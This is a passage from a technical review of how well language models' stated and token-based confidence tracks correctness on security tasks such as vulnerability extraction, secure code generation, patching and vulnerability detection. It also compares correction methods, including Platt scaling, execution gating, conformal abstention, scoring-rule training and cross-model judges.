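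The ECE of 0.91 for CVE generation points to overconfidence, because the fine-tuned GPT-4o got no CVEs right. But the figure can't be exact, because Mezzi and colleagues give a Brier score of 0.98. If every answer is wrong, the ECE is the average confidence and the Brier score is the average squared confidence, which can't be larger. The 0.87 for attack vectors is also odd, because every attack vector the model named was correct. It named only 9% of the ones it should have, so the researchers probably counted omissions as errors.

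Another reason to be careful with the fine-tuning results is that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical precision and recall for all nine kinds of fact. This would be very unlikely for models from two companies and may be a mistake in the tables. The test set for generation was also tiny. GPT-4o's scores for goals, type and country with examples or fine-tuning are all multiples of 0.04, as they would be for 25 groups. Its scores with instructions only are not multiples of 0.04, so they probably cover more groups, and some of the difference between the two sets of scores may come from the different questions.

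The results still show that GPT-4o's token probabilities were a poor guide to most of these facts, and that neither examples nor fine-tuning reliably fixed them. The size of the effect in any one cell is much less certain.

### Questions without the facts needed to answer them

An older benchmark avoids some of these problems by asking questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as factories and power plants. One of its six datasets has 466 true-or-false questions about vulnerabilities published in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each prompt includes the vulnerability's official description. A companion dataset of the same size omits it.

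A model has no way to determine the answers in the companion dataset, so it should return "X", the instructed response when it isn't confident. In an example from Bhusal and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 gives a definite answer anyway. This is a single conversation with a now very old model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

The design is still useful because researchers know in advance that any confident answer is unjustified, so they don't have to decide what counts as correct. The same approach works for detection rules. Garg and colleagues used a version of it when they deliberately gave their generator incomplete descriptions.

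### Stated confidence in generated code

Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. They collected 20 programs per task from each model at each of six temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token), 36,000 programs in total. They ran every program in an isolated environment, first against functional tests and then against an exploit. A program counted as secure only if it passed all the functional tests and the exploit failed.

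The main results for stated confidence, averaged over the six temperatures, were:

| Model | Secure programs | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess | False Trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.463 | 0.377 | 0.12 | 33.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17% | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.14 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.06 | 38.3% |

The constant-guess column, which isn't in the study, shows the Brier score for giving every program the model's average success rate $b$. That score is $b(1-b)$. All three models did worse than this, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's score was about six times as high. Ignoring its stated confidence and giving each of its programs a 6% chance of being secure would have produced much smaller errors.

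Changing the temperature barely mattered. GPT-4o-mini's ECE stayed between 0.456 and 0.481, so randomness in the writing of the code doesn't explain the overconfidence.

Siddiq and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points for the False Trust rates. That is roughly what 2,000 independent programs would give, but the 20 programs for each task aren't independent, since they tended to be nearly all secure or nearly all insecure. If every program for a task had the same outcome, each model would effectively have only 100 observations, and the interval for GPT-4o-mini would be about ±9 points. The overconfidence is far too large to be an accident of the sample, but the exact figures could look quite different on another 100 tasks.

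### How often high-confidence code is insecure

The False Trust rate is a share of all outputs, but Siddiq and colleagues interpret it as the error rate among high-confidence outputs. They say that GPT-4o-mini's programs are insecure about 33% of the time when its confidence is above 0.8. An engineer deciding whether to skip the review of high-confidence code would need the error rate for that code, but 33% is not the correct figure.

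The right value has a different denominator. Let FT be the False Trust rate, $S$ the share of all programs that are secure, and $H$ the share that are secure and also got at least 0.8. Since $H$ can't be larger than $S$,

$$\Pr(\text{insecure} \mid p \ge 0.8) = \frac{\text{FT}}{\text{FT} + H} \ge \frac{\text{FT}}{\text{FT} + S}.$$

For GPT-4o-mini this gives 33.9 / (33.9 + 14.0), so at least 71% of its high-confidence programs were insecure. The minimum is 51% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 86% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These minimums assume that every secure program got a confidence of 0.8 or more. Of all GPT-4o-mini's programs, 86% were insecure, so a threshold of 0.8 helps somewhat at best.

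A later table in the same study supports the same conclusion. It lists a False Trust rate of 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini on half of the tasks, before any repair. This figure makes sense only as an error rate among high-confidence programs, because about 7% of all programs in that half were secure and so at most 93% could be wrong. On that reading, the corresponding error rates were 62% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 100% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

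But some of these errors are less dangerous because the code didn't work. The study's prompt assumed working code, while its label counted broken code as insecure, and this mismatch inflates False Trust as well as the average gap. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked, and 14% worked and were secure, so 22% worked but had the vulnerability. Working but vulnerable code can therefore account for at most 22 of the 34 points of False Trust, and at least 12 points must be code that failed its functional tests. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, at least 30 of the 38 points were broken code.

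A programmer who runs the tests will catch the broken programs, but broken detection rules are harder to notice. A rule that looks for the wrong log field usually raises no error and never matches. It may therefore be right to count broken rules among the dangerous outputs, as long as the prompt also includes a question about them.

### Two baselines for the same programs

The study's second set of results for stated security confidence, from its comparison of security with function, has the same secure rates as the main results. These are apparently the same programs with different confidence attached:

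| Model | ECE, main results | ECE, second set | False Trust, main results | False Trust, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.41 | 33.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.25 | 0.16 | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.24 | 38.3% | 9.0% |

Siddiq and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they describe only one prompt for security confidence. They may have asked the models twice, perhaps with slightly different wording. If so, the change in results is itself a finding, because Qwen3-Coder-Next had the worst False Trust rate in one set of results and the best in the other.

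The second set also lowers the minimum error among high-confidence programs, to 55% for GPT-4o-mini, 36% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 59% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These are still well above the 20% or less that a calibrated model would have at a confidence of 0.8 or more. Both sets therefore support the conclusion that high confidence is unsafe to rely on, but anyone quoting a precise False Trust rate from this study should say which set it comes from.

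### Other ways of getting a confidence figure

Siddiq and colleagues also compared stated confidence with other sources of a figure. The ECE for security varied enormously:

| Source of confidence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated when asked | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Token probabilities | 0.79–0.81 | 0.80–0.81 | not available |
| Stated after listing possible vulnerabilities, temperature 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
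| Stated after listing possible vulnerabilities, temperature 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Share of 20 programs that passed the tests | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros in the last row have no practical meaning, since that figure comes from the test results themselves.

Token probabilities were the worst source of confidence scores. About 86% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure, and the False Trust rate for token probabilities was about 85%, so nearly every insecure program got a token confidence of 0.8 or more.

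Having the model list possible vulnerabilities first looks like the most promising approach, at least at higher temperatures. At temperature 0, it left all three models worse calibrated than simply asking. At 0.6, it gave GPT-4o-mini an ECE of 0.12, and Siddiq and colleagues report values of about 0.07 at the highest temperatures. But most of this improvement comes from lower confidence. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell from about 70% at temperature 0 to 23% at 0.6, much closer to its success rate of 14%.

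Lower confidence scores reduce ECE whether or not they help an engineer find the insecure programs. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini's Brier score with this method was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have got by always guessing its average success rate. These results don't show that the confidence scores separated secure programs from insecure ones any better than a constant would. An AUROC would show whether they did, but the study doesn't include one.

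It is also unclear why temperature mattered so much here when it hardly affected the plain stated confidence. Siddiq and colleagues say in one place that the method uses a single request and in another that it requires several generations. Averaging several answers would pull the confidence away from the extremes, which might explain part of the drop.

### Patches to real software projects

To see whether the results hold in more realistic work, Siddiq and colleagues gave the same models 125 tasks from real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. Each prompt contained a CVE description and some of the project's code, and the model had to write a patch for the vulnerability. The researchers then built the project, ran its tests and tried the exploit.

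The comparison below uses their second baseline, as they do. Average confidence is the published gap plus the share of secure outputs.

| Model | Task | Secure | Average stated confidence | ECE | False Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Small programs | 14% | 54% | 0.41 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Patches | 16% | 86% | 0.70 | 83% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Small programs | 17% | 24% | 0.16 | 10% |
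| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Patches | 11% | 83% | 0.72 | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Small programs | 6% | 26% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Patches | 7% | 79% | 0.73 | 74% |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would filter out few insecure patches. Across all four languages, more than 99% of GPT-4o-mini's insecure patches got a confidence of at least 0.8, as did about four fifths of those from the other two models. In Java and Python, GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rate and its share of secure patches add up to 100%, so all of its insecure patches in those languages got at least 0.8.

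Siddiq and colleagues attribute the deterioration to the complexity of real projects, such as dependencies between files, and to patches that don't build. The main change was in confidence, which rose by 32 to 59 percentage points, while the success rate rose slightly for two of the three models. Complexity would explain a lower success rate, but not higher confidence, even if models fail to lower their confidence on harder tasks.

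The change of task is a more likely reason. With the small programs, the models wrote code for a request and then had to say whether it was secure. With the patches, they had to fix a vulnerability named in the prompt, so asking them afterwards about security was close to asking whether they had followed instructions. A fair test of complexity would compare patches for small programs with patches for large ones. The patch results may be the better guide to detection rules anyway, because writing a rule also means responding to a vulnerability named in the prompt.

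The study's figures all show worse calibration on patches, but the size of the deterioration differs between tables. Siddiq and colleagues say that calibration error roughly triples to quadruples, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by a factor of only 1.7. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, ECE increased by 0.49 in the comparison above and by 0.19 in the separate analysis of build failures. That analysis gives Gemini-2.0-Flash an ECE of 0.891 on patches, although its ECE was no higher than 0.76 in any of the four languages. Pooling the languages can't give a higher ECE than the worst of them, so the two tables must cover different sets of patches, possibly because the build analysis includes patches that couldn't be merged into the project.

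### Telling vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable

The models discussed so far were overconfident in their own work. When models judge other code, they can err just as badly by flagging safe code as vulnerable. In *The state of AI for security*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) presents the Deception Benchmark, which it released in September 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. About half of the samples are safe but contain something that looks like a vulnerability. For instance, a program may put user input into a database query, which suggests SQL injection, but use a mechanism that prevents the input from acting as a command.

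AWS scored 12 models on 9,695 samples. Each model judged the samples once with a direct question and once with a prompt that asked for proof of an exploit. Some of the results were:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerabilities missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof of exploit | Vulnerabilities missed, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
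| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

When asked directly, most models called almost everything vulnerable. Asking for proof of an exploit reduced false alarms but made every model miss more real vulnerabilities. For Claude Opus 5, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 79.3%. AWS suggests that a tool's false-alarm and miss rates should both be below 10% before production use, and no model achieved this with either prompt.

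The false alarms would matter even more outside the benchmark, where less than half of suspicious-looking code is likely to be exploitable. If one suspicious sample in ten were vulnerable, about 20% of Claude Opus 5's alerts under the direct question would be right. About 42% of GPT-5.4's alerts would be right with the request for proof, but it would miss a third of the vulnerabilities.

The code experiments didn't test whether models are overconfident because they can't see the environment their output will run in. That explanation can be examined with 2,707 of the samples, in which the code stays the same but the deployment around it changes. For example, the model may be shown the code alongside a network policy that blocks the connection an attack needs. AWS reports that the models did worse on these samples and tended to ignore the policy. So giving a model facts about its environment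 may not be enough. An engineer who adds a description of the organisation's logs to a rule-writing prompt should still test whether the model uses it.

The error rates are higher than they would be on a typical code base because AWS designed the benchmark to be difficult. It tested draft samples against leading models and discarded or hardened those that the models got right easily. This could also distort comparisons, since any model used for the filtering would be at an unfair disadvantage. The labels seem sound, as a human review of 100 random samples found no errors, though this is compatible with a true labeling error rate of up to about 3%.

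The Deception Benchmark records verdicts but not confidence, so it can't show whether the models were overconfident. A model that answers "vulnerable" with 55% confidence gets the same score as one that answers with 99%. If AWS collected a probability with each verdict, the same samples could test the calibration of current models.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are well behind current models, which are clearly more capable in security. But the tests of newer models discussed here mostly count errors without recording confidence, so it is uncertain whether the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed.

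Part of the gap in the code experiments has probably narrowed, because newer models more often write code that runs. SecurityBrief US describes tests by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx, in which the newest models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. A measure that counts broken code as insecure would improve as a result, even if the models' stated confidence stayed the same.

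Security has not kept up, and only 24% to 36% of the newest models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. A model calibrated on these tasks would state an average confidence in that range. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next stated 79% to 86% confidence in their patches, and any model that was as confident in its code on these tasks would still be badly overconfident.

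Newer models have not consistently been better at judging whether code is safe. Claude Opus 5 flagged less than half as much safe code as Claude Opus 4.8 under the direct question. Accuracy fell across the GPT models, from 60.2% for GPT-5.4 to 56.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the way AWS selected its samples may have contributed to this.

In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all newer than GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, were overconfident. This is the closest evidence on the confidence of recent models, but the experiment tested factual questions rather than security tasks, and several of these models now have successors.

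Reports from practice suggest that current tools still present weak findings as firm ones. SC Media's *AI security's cost bottleneck isn't tokens* gives figures from Contrast Security, which sells its own security products. Its researchers ran the same Claude-based scanner three times on the same 50,000 lines of code, and only about 17% of the findings matched. The severity of a repeated finding sometimes changed too, so a team that read only the "high" findings would read different ones after each scan. Mezzi and colleagues found much steadier results when they repeated their extraction task ten times, but they measured average scores, which can stay level while individual answers change.

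SC Media also describes a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. After a few hours of work, curl's developers concluded that only one was real and that its severity was low. "Confirmed" implies near certainty, so the label was overconfident for the other four, though five findings are far too few to estimate an error rate.

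## Methods for correcting a model's confidence

A team that knows a model is overconfident can correct for it. The simplest way is to adjust the model's confidence scores using its past results. More ambitious methods test its output, let it abstain, retrain it or ask another model. Nearly all of these methods can bring average confidence closer to accuracy, but fewer make it easier to pick out bad outputs by their confidence scores. Researchers have tried only some of these methods on security tasks.

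### Adjusting the figures afterwards

Recalibration needs a record of past outputs, each with the model's confidence and a verdict on whether it was right. Take an invented record of 200 detection rules:

| Stated confidence | Rules | Rules that worked | Corrected by isotonic regression | Corrected by Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 18 (45%) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 33 (55%) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
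| 0.9 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the record:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here the best fit is about $a = 0.40$ and $b = -0.45$. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape for the correction. It replaces each stated confidence with the share of rules that worked at that level, but the corrected figure can never fall as the stated one rises. If 65% of the rules rated 0.8 had worked, a higher share than of those rated 0.9, it would have merged the two groups and given both 0.62. This flexibility makes it more likely to fit chance patterns in a small record, which is why studies of code usually prefer Platt scaling.

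Platt scaling turns a stated 0.9 into about 0.6, which is right on average. But the 60 good rules and the 40 bad ones all had the same 0.9, so they all get the same 0.6. The engineer knows to expect 40 failures but still has to read all 100 rules to find them. Platt scaling also keeps the rules in the same order (as long as $a$ is positive), so AUROC, which measures ranking, doesn't change.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) shows that rescaling can lower a model's calibration error without making its confidence more useful. Across three older models and several coding tasks, Platt scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.03. Some of that drop came from "bucket collapse". When confidence has little to do with correctness, Platt scaling fits a nearly flat curve, which gives every output about the average success rate. ECE is then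 close to zero, but the scores barely distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. For this reason, the study also reports a skill score, which is the proportional improvement in Brier score over a constant guess. For program repair, rescaling didn't improve the skill score with any source of confidence.

Platt scaling also put all of a model's answers into a single confidence bin on a security task, for most of the models tested. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 open models try to fix 1,041 vulnerabilities in JavaScript and TypeScript code. A fix counted as correct if a tool that inspects code without running it no longer flagged the vulnerability and raised no new alarm. They calculated confidence from token probabilities and fitted the calibration curves on 1,615 other vulnerabilities from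 the same benchmark. Platt scaling put every fix into one bin for 8 of the 14 models when confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and for 11 when it was the ordinary average.

Lin and colleagues suspected that averaging the token probabilities was the problem. Most tokens in a patch are easy to predict, and one wrong edit can ruin it, so they tried using only the lowest token probability in the patch. This made the confidence scores more varied, and they collapsed for only 2 models. For the other 12, however, the Brier score stayed within about 0.01 of what a constant guess would get, so the confidence scores were hardly more informative.

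They also tried a local version of Platt scaling, which sorts the fixes into clusters of similar code and fits a separate curve to each cluster. Because the curves differ, this can change how the fixes rank by confidence as well as the confidence levels themselves. The method helped, but less for vulnerabilities than for edits requested by code reviewers. The published figures come from the best of the settings they tried.

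A correction also depends on the kind of task it was fitted on. If the 200 rules above were all for path traversal, the curve would still turn 0.9 into 0.6 for SQL injection, even if only 30% of the SQL injection rules worked. Results from Lin and colleagues for six Llama, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5 models give some idea of the size of the problem. An edit counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human edit. After Platt scaling, ECE was between 0.03 and 0.12 on bug fixes, where the calibration and test examples came from the same benchmark. It was between 0.14 and 0.31 on reviewers' requests, where the calibration examples came from a different collection. Part of the difference may come from the task itself.

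Replacing the curve with a much more powerful model doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and averaged 0.24 on six other sets of questions.

### Testing before asking

Siddiq and colleagues recommend execution gating, which runs the functional tests first and considers the model's confidence only for programs that pass. Dropping the broken programs in this way lowered ECE by 31% to 39%. The method needs no retraining, but it requires tests and discards many programs.

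They rate gating as the most effective of the methods they tried. But since their label counts broken programs as insecure, discarding them raises the secure share of what remains, and any overconfident model looks better as a result. To see how much this matters, imagine that each model had given every program the same confidence, equal to its overall average:

| Model | Programs discarded | ECE before | ECE after | Constant confidence, before | Constant confidence, after |
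|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 46% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

For all three models, the imaginary constant improves more than the real confidence figures did. The change in the mix of programs could therefore explain the whole reduction, and the study reports no AUROC, which might have shown some other benefit.

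Gating is still sensible because it removes broken programs, and running the programs is a more reliable way to find the broken ones than asking the model. A team could do the same with detection rules by replaying a known attack and dropping every rule that doesn't match it. This would catch a rule with a misspelt log field. The replay would also have to include harmless traffic to catch a rule that flags many legitimate customers.

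### Repair guided by confidence

If low confidence marks a doubtful program, the model could perhaps fix it, and Siddiq and colleagues built a loop to do this. They split the 100 tasks in half and used one half to fit a correction for security confidence, a logistic regression that also counted risky patterns in the code, such as calls to `pickle` or `eval`. On the other half, they flagged every program with a corrected confidence below 0.5. They returned each flagged program to the model with the original task and an instruction to fix the vulnerabilities and keep the program working. The model had up to three attempts and stopped early if its corrected confidence reached 0.5.

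| Model | Secure programs, before and after | Working programs, before and after | Flagged programs made secure | Working programs that broke | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.9% → 3.7% | 29.5% → 12.4% | 1.0% | 69% | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 15.5% → 15.5% | 59.0% → 54.7% | 0% | 7% | 0.20 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5.8% → 2.4% | 15.4% → 6.6% | 2.4% | 70% | 0.22 → 0.74 |

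Two of the three models ended with about half as many secure programs as they started with, and calibration got worse for all three. As with the patches to real projects, the models may simply have been confident that they had followed the instruction.

Doubt failed to help mainly because a low score doesn't identify the faulty line or a safe alternative. The model had to find both with the same knowledge it had used to write the flaw. The models fixed up to 3.2% of the vulnerabilities that need only an extra check on the input, but none of those that require replacing an unsafe function, for example `pickle` with the safer `json`. Instead, they tended to keep the unsafe call and add superficial checks around it.

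Siddiq and colleagues' figures clearly show that the repair was poor, but give little evidence for their conclusion that the filter worked and the repair was the bottleneck. Between 85% and 94% of the programs were insecure to begin with, so a filter that flagged every program would have been right about that often. The study doesn't report how many of the flagged programs were secure.

The instruction to keep the program working may have discouraged the models from replacing functions. Siddiq and colleagues therefore ran a single repair attempt, without the confidence filter, on 1,560 programs that needed a function replaced, and explicitly allowed breaking changes. GPT-4o-mini removed the vulnerability in 35% of cases and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 42%, up from zero. But many of the new programs no longer fitted the tests, often because they used a different data format or had renamed functions.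 Only 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were both secure and working, and none of Gemini-2.0-Flash's were. Qwen3-Coder-Next removed almost no vulnerabilities and broke every working program it changed.

Worked examples produced a similar pattern. When the prompt included two handwritten pairs of vulnerable and secure code for the right category of flaw, the models removed the vulnerability in 61% to 65% of cases, but only 0.4% to 3.3% of the programs were secure and worked. Adding written reasoning to the examples (chain of thought) reduced the share of programs that were secure and worked to zero for all three models.

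Siddiq and colleagues argue that the removal rate measures security better here, because programs can fail the tests over details such as the missing line break described earlier, GPT-4o-mini's most common failure. But at least 93% of the programs failed their tests, and it is unclear how many would have stayed secure once someone got them running.

### Agreement across samples

Measuring agreement across repeated samples requires no labelled data, and in one of the studies described earlier, agreement separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. However, high agreement indicates a correct answer only if the model's mistakes vary from one sample to the next.

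Detection rules can easily violate this assumption. A model might draft the rule for the Jira add-on 20 times and use "../../" as the search pattern every time. The drafts would agree perfectly, but all 20 might miss the same percent-encoded attack. An attacker needs only one variant that every draft misses, and such a variant is easier to find when the drafts are more alike.

Averaging several confidence figures has similar limits. Damani and colleagues had a model assess the same answer repeatedly and averaged the confidence figures. Its Brier score improved only modestly, because the model tended to give nearly the same figure each time.

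### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, which starts with $n$ labelled examples and gives each a score $S_i$ that is higher the worse the correct answer fits the model's output. The threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For a new question, the method returns every answer that scores $\tau$ or less.

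Suppose a model has to name the attacker group behind a threat report, and the team has 99 labelled reports and accepts a 10% error rate. The threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new report comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

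$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new question, $Y_{n+1}$ its correct answer and $\mathcal{C}$ the returned set. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated. A bad model simply gets larger sets, which may contain so many groups that they don't help.

The 90% is also an average across reports. If one report in ten uses deliberately misleading evidence, the set could contain the right group for 95% of ordinary reports and only 45% of misleading ones, and the guarantee would still hold.

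Countless different detection rules can do the same job, so a set of answers makes little sense for them and abstention suits them better. The model submits a rule only if its confidence passes a threshold, which the team chooses from labelled examples. Some methods limit the probability that the model answers and is wrong, while *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* aims to limit the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the model answers. The first probability, like the False Trust rate, is a share of all cases, so it can be small even when half the submitted rules are bad. An engineer deciding whether to deploy rules without review therefore needs a limit on the error rate among submitted rules.

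All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their joint probability. Small changes can violate this assumption. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and questions the same but changed settings such as the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. Across 8 models and 4 benchmarks, tests that used the same settings throughout could substantially overstate how often the sets would contain the right answer after deployment. A team that calibrates on a full-precision model and then deploys a compressed one can't rely on the original guarantee.

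Attackers who rewrite their requests to get past the rules deliberately violate the assumption that future attacks are drawn at random from the same pool as past ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a different kind of adversary, one that exploits models' tendency to conform to others. A standard repair for shifting data gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new questions. It can't help against this adversary, which leaves the question unchanged, so every example keeps the same weight. Other theory limits how far the guarantee can weaken, but applying it requires knowing how far the new data has moved from the old, which defenders seldom know about an attacker.

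Another approach keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops such a method for cases where an adversary may control the feedback. Its tests include sudden and repeated switches between two sets of general-knowledge questions, with GPT-5.4 and a small Llama model. The method is closer to what security work requires, but it depends on feedback about whether the answers were correct. Engineers soon hear about false positives, but a missed attack may produce no feedback for months, or ever.

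### Training on a scoring rule

Retraining addresses one suspected cause of overconfidence, a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence $q$ with each answer and added a Brier penalty to the reward:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

with $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

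$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that its answer is right, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.27. Under the ordinary reward, both earn 0.6 on average.

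Some proper scoring rules fail in this role. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would score at best −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, so the model would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. Their training gave an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 for ordinary training, and an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.50, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 from ordinary training, but an engineer would still find the model's confidence a poor guide. On unfamiliar questions,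 the model's confidence in incompatible answers also tended to add up to more than 1.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Damani and colleagues found that just prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Newer studies have had mixed results with the same kind of reward. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way kept its stated confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81, though the researchers had done little tuning. Supervised training, in which the model learns from examples with suitable confidence levels, lowered the same model's ECE to 0.031 on familiar questions.

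*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* offers an explanation for such failures. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and before training the three models in the study gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. In a simplified model of the process, the push on each confidence value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

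where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states value $i$, $\eta_i$ is its internal score for that value, $u_i$ is the reward the value earns on average and $J$ is the average over all values. A confidence that the model states once in 100 attempts gets at most a hundredth of the push, even if it is the right one.

The study's remedy is to spread out the confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target halfway between the share of correct answers to that question and its own result, so if 60% are correct, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Supervised training on these targets comes first, with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, and then the usual reward. For Qwen3-8B, with the reward of Damani and colleagues, the extra stage produced these averages over 16 benchmarks:

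| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Supervised stage, then reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All the training questions were mathematical. On the other tasks, the supervised stage alone nearly halved the ECE but made the ranking worse. With the reward alone, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 in the study's test results, so its claim that the reward alone fails to improve ranking during training is too strong.

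*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that models trained with several rewards of this type remain overconfident overall. Its own method gives the best combination of ranking and calibration in its tests. Damani and colleagues' reward beats it only on ECE for familiar tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

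A team would need access to the model's weights and thousands of automatically graded tasks to apply any of this to detection rules. The grading is harder to get right, because training would make the model's confidence match whatever the grader counts as a good rule. If the grader tests rules only against attacks, the model will learn to predict whether its rules catch attacks but may still badly misjudge whether they raise false alarms.

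### Judges from another model family

A team that can't retrain the model can have a different model judge its output. This should reduce self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own writing, but it helps less with mistakes that models share.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Being from the same company raised the overlap by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of it remains when the judge comes from a different company. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so choosing the most accurate judge available can increase the overlap.

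Kim and colleagues also used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the same company.

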